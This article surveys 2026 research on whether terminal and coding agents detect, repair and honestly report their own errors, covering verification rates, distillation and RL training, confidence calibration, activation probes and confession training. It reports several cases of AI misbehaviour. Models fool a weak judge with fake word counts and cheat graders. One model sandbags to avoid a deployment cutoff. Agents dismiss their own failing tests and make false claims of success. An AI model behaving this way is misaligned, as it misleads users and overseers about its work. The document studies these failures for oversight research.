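An agent that works in a terminal, where it types commands and reads the output, can look for mistakes by compiling its program, running it on an example, or inspecting the file it produced, without relying on its own confidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks expose real errors, then trained three models to check and repair their work.

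### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

Luo and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and six from the Qwen family, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task. This version came out in May to correct faults in 28 of the tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026), and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since replaced it. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a computer to work on, and an official test then checks whether the agent succeeded.

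In one task, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks proofs. The agent filled the proof's two gaps and ran the compiler, which rejected one of the new steps. The agent replaced that step, compiled the proof without errors and stopped. The official test then passed.

To measure detection, Luo and colleagues needed to know whether the first complete solution was right and what the agent's own check of it showed. They worked this out in four steps:

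1. Three AI judges read the log of the run, without seeing the official result, and find the command after which a complete solution first exists. It may be wrong, but it must attempt the whole task.
2. The judges look at the agent's first checks of that solution, up to its first repair, and decide whether they exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result. A remark such as "looks correct" doesn't count as a check, because the agent must gather some outside evidence.
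3. Luo and colleagues start a fresh copy of the computer, replay the agent's commands up to the one found in step 1, and run the official test on the result.
4. They compare this test result with the outcome of the agent's check, and record whether the final solution passed.

In the Coq run, the first solution failed the official test, the agent's check exposed an error, and the final solution passed, so the run counts as a case of error detection and repair.

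The replay worked in 98% of attempts, but the judges are less reliable. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, each judge alone was fully right 77% to 87% of the time about whether there was a complete solution, whether the agent checked it, and what the check showed. Luo and colleagues used the judges' majority verdict.

### What the checks caught

The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions without instructions to do so from Terminus-2, the simple program that connected them to the terminal. On average, the checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

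False alarms were rare, with 90.25% of correct solutions passing their checks. Solutions that failed a check were wrong 92.65% of the time, but those that passed were right only 51.52% of the time.

A clean check is such weak evidence partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100, about 32 were right and 68 wrong, and roughly 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones got a clean check. A clean check therefore raised the chance that a solution was right from 32% to about 52%, which is still little better than even, while an exposed error lowered it to about 7%.

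The repair rate may be low partly because evidence of an error appears late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by older models. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but showed no sign of failure until about step 16. "Past recovery" is judged in hindsight and means only that the agent never recovered.

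Luo and colleagues define detection generously. An error counts as detected if the output of a check contradicts the task, even if the agent doesn't notice at first. By this rule, the agent that saw "not a number" where the documentation called for 0, and accepted it, would count as having detected its error.

Agents often dismiss failed tests of their own work. In the FeatureArc experiment, Wang and colleagues found 367 stages in which the agent's last test of its work failed. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its changes, but it had confirmed this on the original code in only 23. Some of the dismissals may have been correct, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests of the new feature.

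The agents' tests were also much less informative in FeatureArc. Stages passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's own last test passed, and 45.2% of the time when it failed. The timing of the checks probably explains much of the difference from Luo and colleagues' results. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a first solution, when crude errors remain, while Wang and colleagues looked at the last test of each stage, after the agent had probably fixed most errors that its tests could expose.

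### Why wrong solutions pass

An agent's tests can pass because they don't cover the faulty part of its work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines failed attempts to write finite element solvers, programs that calculate, for example, how a structure deforms under load. Most often, the agents tested too few cases or checked only general properties that a wrong result can also have. In 4.4% of the failed submissions, the tests were too permissive to catch meaningful numerical errors. In another 6.0%, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted it without retesting.

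Agents may be better at building software than at testing it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had six agents write tests for 165 applications from a written specification, and ran the tests on copies of each application with a fault inserted. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. Programs that the agents built from the same specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests. The agents' own tests were seldom wrong, since 88% passed on the correct program. Agents could catch even fewer of their own errors, because an agent that misreads a requirement may repeat the misreading in its test. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent tested every requirement and its tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. Each stage was either the first in its task or directly followed one that had passed. Faulty logic or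 a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures.

Telling agents to test more does not seem to help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed four models' instructions to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of programming issues each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

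*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven models' runs on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks. Messages that sent an agent back to check its work when it tried to finish raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 points, depending on their wording and timing. A separate critic that started fresh raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points. The critic added 13% to 25% to the cost of a run, while the messages that refused to accept the work as finished added 60% to 76%, so higher spending on checks can't explain the critic's advantage.

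In one of these tasks, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own comparisons of the two programs passed. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which broke the required record format. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it. It could have run that test itself, but its comparisons hadn't covered that case.

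### How many failures an agent could report

Luo and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of how many failures a perfectly honest agent could report. Out of 100 wrong first solutions:

- the agent detects about 61 and repairs about 30 of those
- about 31 are known to the agent but unrepaired
- about 39 are not detected.

This leaves about 70 failures, and the agent has evidence of 31 of them, or about 45%. Luo and colleagues don't make this estimate. It comes from multiplying their averages and ignores every check after the first.

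With d for the detection rate and r for the repair rate, the share is

reportable share of remaining failures = d(1 − r) ÷ (1 − dr)

This share falls as repair improves. If the agents still detected 61% of their errors but repaired 75% of those, only 28% of the remaining failures would be reportable. There would be fewer failures in total, but the 39 undetected ones would remain.

The next table applies the formula to individual models.

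| Model | Final accuracy | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Reportable share of remaining failures (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.7% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 65% |
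| Average of all ten | 57.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 45% |

The most capable agents could report the smallest share of their failures. They repair most of the errors they detect, so the failures that remain are mostly ones they missed. They also detect a smaller share of their errors than weaker models do, perhaps because those models' mistakes are cruder and any test run would expose them.

The 45% could be off in either direction, but later checks suggest that it is too low. Average accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first solution and the last. Fixing errors that the first check had exposed accounts for about 18.5 of those points, calculated model by model. So in roughly 7 of every 100 runs, the agent fixed an error that its first check had missed, and those errors shouldn't count among the remaining failures.

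Two other considerations suggest the estimate is too high. The agent may never have noticed some of the errors that count as detected. It may also have attempted a repair, seen a clean second check, and wrongly concluded that the problem was gone. Luo and colleagues didn't study what agents tell their users at the end of a run. A later section covers that topic.

The repair rate may also depend on the time available. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus-2 than with OpenAI's Codex, and that a larger budget for each task eliminated the difference. An agent without enough time to fix a known fault could still report it if it reserves time to do so.

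### Learning to check from a teacher

A common way to improve a small model (the student) is to train it to imitate complete runs by a stronger one (the teacher). These runs show how the teacher checks and repairs its own solutions, but in use the student has to check the solutions it wrote itself, which contain different errors. Imitation training for SCoRe and training on planted errors both suffered from a similar mismatch.

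Luo and colleagues' method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), has the teacher work on the student's solutions instead:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over the same terminal, with the full history of the run. An added instruction tells it to check the solution against the task's requirements, repair any defects and check again.
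3. Luo and colleagues keep the run only if the final result passes the official test, and they delete the added instruction.
4. The student trains on the combined run by supervised fine-tuning, but imitates only the teacher's part.

The loss is the sum, over the teacher's actions only, of

−log P(teacher's action | the task and everything that came before it)

The student's part still matters because it is included in "everything that came before". The student learns what a better checker would do next, given the student's own work.

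The instruction in step 2 addresses several of the weaknesses described above. Under it, the teacher must not derive a test's expected result from the program under test, must provide evidence from after the last change, and must prove that a failure comes from the solution rather than a faulty check before changing anything. Because Luo and colleagues delete the instruction before training, the student has to learn to check this way without a prompt.

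The errors in this training data are real mistakes the student made before training. The data don't change as the student improves, so some mismatch between these errors and the student's current ones could return. Step 3 also removes every run in which the teacher failed to fix the solution, so the student never trains on a run that ends with a statement that a known fault remains.

The three students were Qwen3.5 models, and the teacher was GLM-5.2. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on the teacher's complete runs, using the same tasks and the same number of examples (about 7,500). The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from Python projects, and the training didn't target it.

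| Student | Terminal-Bench: untrained | Terminal-Bench: whole teacher runs | Terminal-Bench: SCVD | SWE-bench: untrained | SWE-bench: whole teacher runs | SWE-bench: SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 9.74 to 16.85 points and beat imitation of whole teacher runs by 4.49 to 8.61 points. On SWE-bench Verified, imitating whole runs sharply lowered scores, by almost 26 points for the smallest student. SCVD mostly avoided this, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.3. These small changes are better evidence that SCVD preserves other skills than that better checking carries over to new tasks.

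Luo and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the solutions that the teacher checks. They trained the 9B student on four sets of runs, each time to imitate only the teacher's checks and repairs. Accuracy was 33.3% with the student's own solutions, 29.2% with the teacher's, and 31.5% and 31.8% with those of the two larger Qwen models. The last two results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so there is little evidence that the solutions must come from the student itself rather than a similar model.

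### Whether detection improved

Luo and colleagues applied their diagnosis to the students before and after training, but they report only how accurate the first solutions were and how many solutions later changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They don't report a detection rate or a repair rate for the trained models, so it is unknown whether SCVD taught the students to detect a larger share of their errors.

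Averaged over the three students, SCVD raised final accuracy by 12.7 points. Better first solutions, produced before any checking, accounted for 5.5 of these points. The other 7.2 came from a larger net gain between first and final solutions, which rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. Because this larger gain came from fewer wrong first solutions, the share of them that ended up right rose from roughly 24% to 35%.

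Better detection alone probably can't explain this rise. Before training, the students repaired an average of 27% of the errors their checks exposed. Even if they had detected every error, repairing them at that rate would have fixed only 27% of the wrong solutions. So the students probably became better at repair, which could account for the whole rise even if detection stayed the same. In that case, by the formula above, they could honestly report a smaller share of their remaining failures than before.

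In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured error detection after training. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write both a patch (a program change meant to fix an issue) and a test of that patch. After imitation training, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct patches and tests that rejected known wrong ones. The wrong patches included the same model's failed attempts at the same issue and versions with inserted faults. A test also lost reward if it approved a wrong patch or rejected a right one.

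They then tried each version of the model on one fixed collection of patches:

| Training | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Imitation | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Imitation, then RL for correct patches only | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Imitation, then RL for patches and tests | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The tests rejected more wrong patches and accepted more correct ones, so the model became better at telling them apart, not just stricter. Most of the improvement after imitation depended on rewarding the model for its tests. As with planted errors in other studies, performance depended on where the errors came from. The trained model's tests rejected 91.0% of patches with familiar types of inserted faults, but only 74.0% of natural wrong patches from independent models.

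Another of Mohsin and colleagues' results comes closer than that collection to measuring how well the model detects its own errors. The model wrote eight patches for each issue and used its tests to pick one. Before training, it picked a correct patch for 33.5% of the issues, compared with 26.0% for a random pick and 46.7% for a perfect one. After training, the figures were 50.5%, 36.0% and 60.7%. Picking with the tests achieved 36% of the possible gain over random picking before training and 59% afterwards. This suggests that the model also became better at telling its correct patches from its incorrect ones.

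The improvement partly carried over to other sets of programming issues. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests accepted 12.7% of wrong patches after reinforcement learning, down from 20.9% before. But correct patches were so rare that they made up only 24.7% of those accepted, so passing the trained model's check was still weak evidence that a patch was correct.

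## Training an agent to predict that it will fail

A patch can pass its author's tests and still be wrong. An agent may have reason to suspect this even when no test has failed, and it could report the suspicion as a probability that the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how good such estimates are without training models to make them, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run or change anything.

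The second agent gave one estimate before the work began, based on the issue and the existing code. It gave another after reviewing the finished patch, and a third after reviewing the patch with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model (share of tasks solved) | Before the work: AUROC | Before the work: ECE | Ordinary review: AUROC | Ordinary review: ECE | Bug search: AUROC | Bug search: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
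| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

After an ordinary review, Gemini's average estimate was 77%, though only 22% of its patches worked. GPT's was 73% and Claude's 61%.

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although the assessor had less information. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first assessor gave it a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact internal name without looking it up. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. The differences in AUROC are not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues find the pattern suggestive because it appears in all three models.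 For GPT, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Searching for bugs gave the best calibration. One patch added a field to the list that a program fetches, and an ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer searching for bugs found that later code dropped the field from the output, and gave the patch 25%. But better calibration didn't always mean better detection. The instruction to search for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on working ones, and rescaling the ordinary estimates cut its ECE much further, to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These look like real gains in discrimination, though again they weren't statistically significant.

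Each model attempted each task once, so these results don't show whether a model recognized that the task was hard or that its run had gone wrong. An estimate made before the work starts can only reflect the task.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to estimate their chance of success. The main agent, Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). At every step, it wrote one action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara chose the final outcome as the target because many routes can lead to the same goal, so there is often no single correct action at a given step.

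During live training, the agent attempts each task six times. The environment reports whether each attempt succeeded, and that outcome becomes the label for every step in the attempt, so no person has to label anything. If an attempt fails after 30 steps, training compares the agent's confidence at each of the 30 steps with 0.

In one version, each step earns

r = [1 − (c − Y)²] + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

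where c is the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and e is 1 if the confidence has the required format. The first term is based on the Brier score, as in RLCR. The second is a small bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%. In a failed attempt, a step with 80% confidence earns 0.36 + 0.064 + 0.2 = 0.624, and a step with 20% confidence earns 0.96 + 0.064 + 0.2 = 1.224.

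Training also rewards success itself. The advantage of a step is

(Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

with both averages taken over the attempts at the same task. Failing on purpose in order to predict the failure correctly therefore doesn't pay.

### Offline training and a very simple rival

Hathidara first trained the model on recordings of the untrained agent, with one attempt per game. The model read a recording up to some step, wrote an action and a confidence, and received a reward that depended partly on how the recorded attempt ended. The table gives the AUROC on recordings of new games.

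| Source of the prediction | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Trained confidence | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and output length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Despite the trained agent's seemingly large gains, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better in two of the three environments. The formula works because failed attempts last longer, so a late step is probably part of a failure. In live ALFWorld runs, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but these successes contained only 5.7% of the steps, so failed attempts must have lasted about four times as long as successful ones on average.

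The agent did learn something beyond this. With the effect of step number and length removed, its confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626 to 0.811, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5. (The WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successes.)

### Live training

In live ALFWorld training, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with all four versions of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

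The bonus for avoiding the extremes probably accounts for much of the remaining calibration error. With the formula above, the agent earns the most on an attempt with no chance of success if it states 14% confidence instead of 0%. The agent trained this way had an average confidence of 16% and an ECE of 0.115. Two versions that used a different bonus had an ECE of about 0.05.

Discrimination also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, where the step number barely helps predict whether an attempt will succeed, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A control agent, trained to write its confidence in the right format but not rewarded for accuracy, reached 0.708. Among the tenth of these early steps where the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did afterward. The agent's success rate stayed at about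 20%.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

The rise in AUROC could come from better estimates of task difficulty, and repeated attempts at the same task make it possible to check this. Suppose two agents each attempt an easy task four times and succeed three times, then attempt a hard task four times and succeed once. For simplicity, each agent gives one confidence per attempt.

| | Easy task, 3 successes | Easy task, 1 failure | Hard task, 1 success | Hard task, 3 failures | Pooled AUROC | Between-task AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
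|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pooled AUROC compares every successful attempt with every failed one, which gives 16 pairs. Agent A ranks nine pairs correctly, one wrongly and six as ties. Each tie counts as half, so it scores (9 + 3) ÷ 16 = 0.75. The between-task AUROC first replaces each confidence with the agent's average for that task, so it measures only whether the agent expects to do better on the easier task. Agent B's average is 50% on both tasks, so it scores 0.5. The within-task AUROC compares successes and failures only at the same task. Agent A gives the same number to all four attempts at a task, so it does no better than chance.

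The next table applies these measures to the live ALFWorld agents. The last column covers the four versions of the reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Trained for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, pooled | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First step, within-task | 0.529 | 0.507 | 0.450–0.602 |
| First three steps, between-task | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| First three steps, within-task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

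The trained agent resembles Agent A. Its first confidence, given before it sees the result of any action, helps to predict which tasks it will fail. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent always gave 50% at the first step when it used its most likely output. After some feedback, though, the untrained agent could already rank the tasks well, and the format-only control did nearly as well as most of the trained agents. Training seems mainly to have moved this ability forward to the first step. It didn't help with choosing tasks. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks in which it had the most early confidence, it would succeed about 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 36% before training.

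There is no good evidence that the agent became better at telling its failing attempts from its successful ones at the same task. Hathidara's main measure, chosen in advance, was this within-task discrimination during the first three steps, and no version of the reward met the criterion. On tasks where the agent had both successes and failures before training and again after it, the measure fell by 0.026 to 0.092. Each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. The agent may also be unable to do much better so early, because the outcome can depend on choices it hasn't yet made.

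This limits what the agent could honestly report. It could report that it usually fails tasks like this one, which would help a user decide whether to assign the task. But it would give much the same warning on an attempt that succeeds, so the warning reflects the task's difficulty and doesn't identify an error.

TextWorld was a partial exception. On tasks that allowed a paired comparison, the within-task AUROC rose after training by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. But the trained agent's overall within-task AUROC for the first three steps was 0.506, below the 0.517 of a format-only control. Hathidara couldn't establish whether rewarding accurate confidence had caused the gain.

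The evidence also comes from small models and single training runs. A 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance. Too few of its tasks had both successes and failures to measure within-task discrimination. In live WebShop runs, both the trained and untrained agents succeeded less than 2% of the time. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so it is unknown whether confidence learned in one would be accurate in another.

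### Reading the agent's activations

An agent might have better information about its chances of success than it states. In 2026, several groups used probes to look for this information in models' internal activations. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to predict failure for three small models. For Qwen2.5-7B on a crafting game, the AUROC was 0.86 after one round of interaction. They used the probes and a few behavioural clues to identify and stop runs that were likely to fail. This cut the text the agent generated by 60.2%, at a setting meant to keep 90% of the successful runs.

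Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used a probe to predict success from a model's activations, averaged over its actions in a run. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.814 on shell commands, 0.842 on database queries and 0.711 on Python, compared with 0.627, 0.624 and 0.555 for the average probability that the model gave to its own words. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used probes to predict whether the program an agent is editing currently passes its tests. Their probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and could predict the results of later edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

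None of these three studies compared the probes with the agent's stated confidence, so they don't show directly that the stated confidence omits information found in the activations. Hathidara's recordings provide closer evidence, though they use word probabilities instead of activations. In ALFWorld, the untrained model's uncertainty about its next words predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.517 for its stated confidence, so the stated confidence did omit useful information. As with RLCR, some of the gain from training may come from the model learning to put into words what its probabilities already contained.

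That information could again be mostly about which tasks are hard, since all of these figures pool different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another once out of ten. A predictor that uses only those two success rates, and nothing from the individual runs, has a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

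They then trained new probes on the runs that Silva and colleagues had collected, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. The probes used activations from no later than the tenth turn to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Their average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely. These results give little reason to think that an agent's early activations indicate that an attempt will fail when the agent doesn't report it. They don't refute Silva and colleagues, whose probes judged the current program throughout a run. They also suggest another explanation for the savings that Ruan and colleagues report, because stopping every attempt at a task the agent usually fails would save text too.

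Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used linear probes, which can find only linear patterns. A nonlinear probe might find more. In one case from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), where a model reasoned at length, a nonlinear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

Failing attempts become easier to recognize as they go on. In runs by Llama models, a monitor of the agent's behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. In the runs from Silva and colleagues, a similar monitor reached 0.656 when given the whole run. Failures were also easier to recognize in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Similarly, the strongest terminal agents detected a smaller share of their own errors.

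## Confession training and what models still fail to report

Most of the training described so far tries to make a model detect more of its errors. Two methods published in late 2025 instead train a model to disclose the errors it has detected. Even if this training worked perfectly, the model would still fail to report the errors it hadn't detected.

### A second output rewarded only for honesty

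OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one of these methods, tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain or ambiguous.

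A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats on a programming test, fools the grader and then admits it, it keeps the reward for the answer and earns another for the admission. If a single reward covered both, the model would lose its reward by admitting the cheating.

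In a published example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, as if it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

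### Training against a weak judge

The letter comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. This judge was bad at counting words. The model being trained learned to fool it with tricks like the bracketed numbers, and the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules.

The model's confessions became more accurate as training went on, until it admitted nearly every failure, even though it could have learned to use them to fool the same judge. Its confessions were also highly accurate when the answer did follow the instructions, so it wasn't just admitting failure every time.

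Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the chances of reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a cheat fools the grader 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge only has to check that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheat earns more reward on average than denying it.

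The argument assumes that the model has detected its error. In the chef example, the model had already written that its counts might be wrong. A model that hasn't detected an error can't report it, and if the judge misses the error too, the model earns its reward for reporting no errors.

### Confessions before and after training

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. They used tests that differed from the training tasks, and each test was designed to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour. Another model, told which behaviour to look for, sorted the confessions into five groups, based on whether the confessing model admitted that the behaviour had broken an instruction, mentioned the behaviour without admitting this, said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred, left it out, or denied it.

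Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because most of those confessions were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit breaking an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. An untrained model that says in its confession that it may have cheated has already considered the possibility, so part of the improvement seems to come from giving a definite answer about suspected faults rather than from noticing new ones.

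Confessions seemed to get worse after training on one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as full admissions. When Barak and colleagues read the cases that fell short, they found that in most of them the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. A user would learn that the answers were wrong, but not that the model could have done better.

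### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% on tests designed to induce misbehaviour. This looks like the share of violations that the model failed to confess, but OpenAI words it as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. The share of violations left unconfessed depends on how common violations are:

unconfessed share of violations = 4.4% ÷ share of cases with a violation

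| Cases with a violation (illustrative) | Violations left unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 8.8% |

A model that broke instructions in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would also score 4.4%. OpenAI says separately that its model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves, so its actual confession rate is probably much higher than zero.

For error detection, the more important finding is why confessions failed. According to OpenAI, almost all of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize that it had made a mistake. If so, the model disclosed nearly everything it detected on these tests. Suppose 20% of cases were violations. Out of 100 violations, the model would confess 78, and more training in candour could add very few of the other 22. (Some of the 22 might be disagreements about what an instruction meant, which are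 not clearly errors at all.)

This finding depends on OpenAI's own reading of the failed confessions, and a missed error can look much like a concealed one. It also comes from tests of behaviour such as scheming and cheating, which models often do knowingly. Barak and colleagues report that a confession is more likely to fail when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. A slip in a long calculation is closer to confusion, so a model trained this way might leave a much larger share of its everyday mistakes unreported.

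### Errors that neither the model nor the judge can see

The judge that grades the confessions has no ground-truth label showing whether the answer broke an instruction. This makes the method easy to apply widely, and Barak and colleagues suggest adding it to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tasks. But it also limits what the training can teach models about detecting their own errors.

| Does the model notice the error? | Could the judge find it unaided? | What the reward encourages |
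|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Admitting the error |
| Yes | No | Admitting it, if the judge can confirm it once the model points it out |
| No | Yes | Checking more carefully, because a false "complied" scores badly |
| No | No | Reporting that the answer complied |

The third row is the only one where confession training could improve detection, up to the level of the judge. In the last row, training could make detection worse. Suppose a model calculates a tax bill using a rule that changed last year, and the judge also uses the old rule. A confession that the calculation is correct earns full marks. If the model questions the rule in one of its training attempts, the judge may mark that confession down as inaccurate. DeepSeek's training for self-assessed proofs had the same weakness when its verifier missed a flaw.

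Judges without ground truth can miss many false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones under any of the prompts tested, including one that gave the full task specification. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, which the false claims also contained. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled runs reached 0.83 on new tasks. A confession judge might do better than these judges, which were older models without special training and had no confession to direct them to a fault. However, the classifier's advantage came from labels based on the true outcomes, which confession training lacks.

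Confessions are also limited because they answer a fixed set of questions. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals such problems because it has no fixed structure. In many of their tests, a monitoring model did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though these tests were mostly about whether something such as a hint had influenced the answer, not whether the monitored model had done anything wrong.

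### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 to admit false answers. They made 770 examples from 385 school-level questions, using each question once with a right answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was correct, and the assistant replies truthfully. In one, the assistant gives "apoptosis" as the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, when the right term is "necrosis", and then admits that it wasn't telling the truth. The model was trained on both replies, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered falsely 39% of the time.

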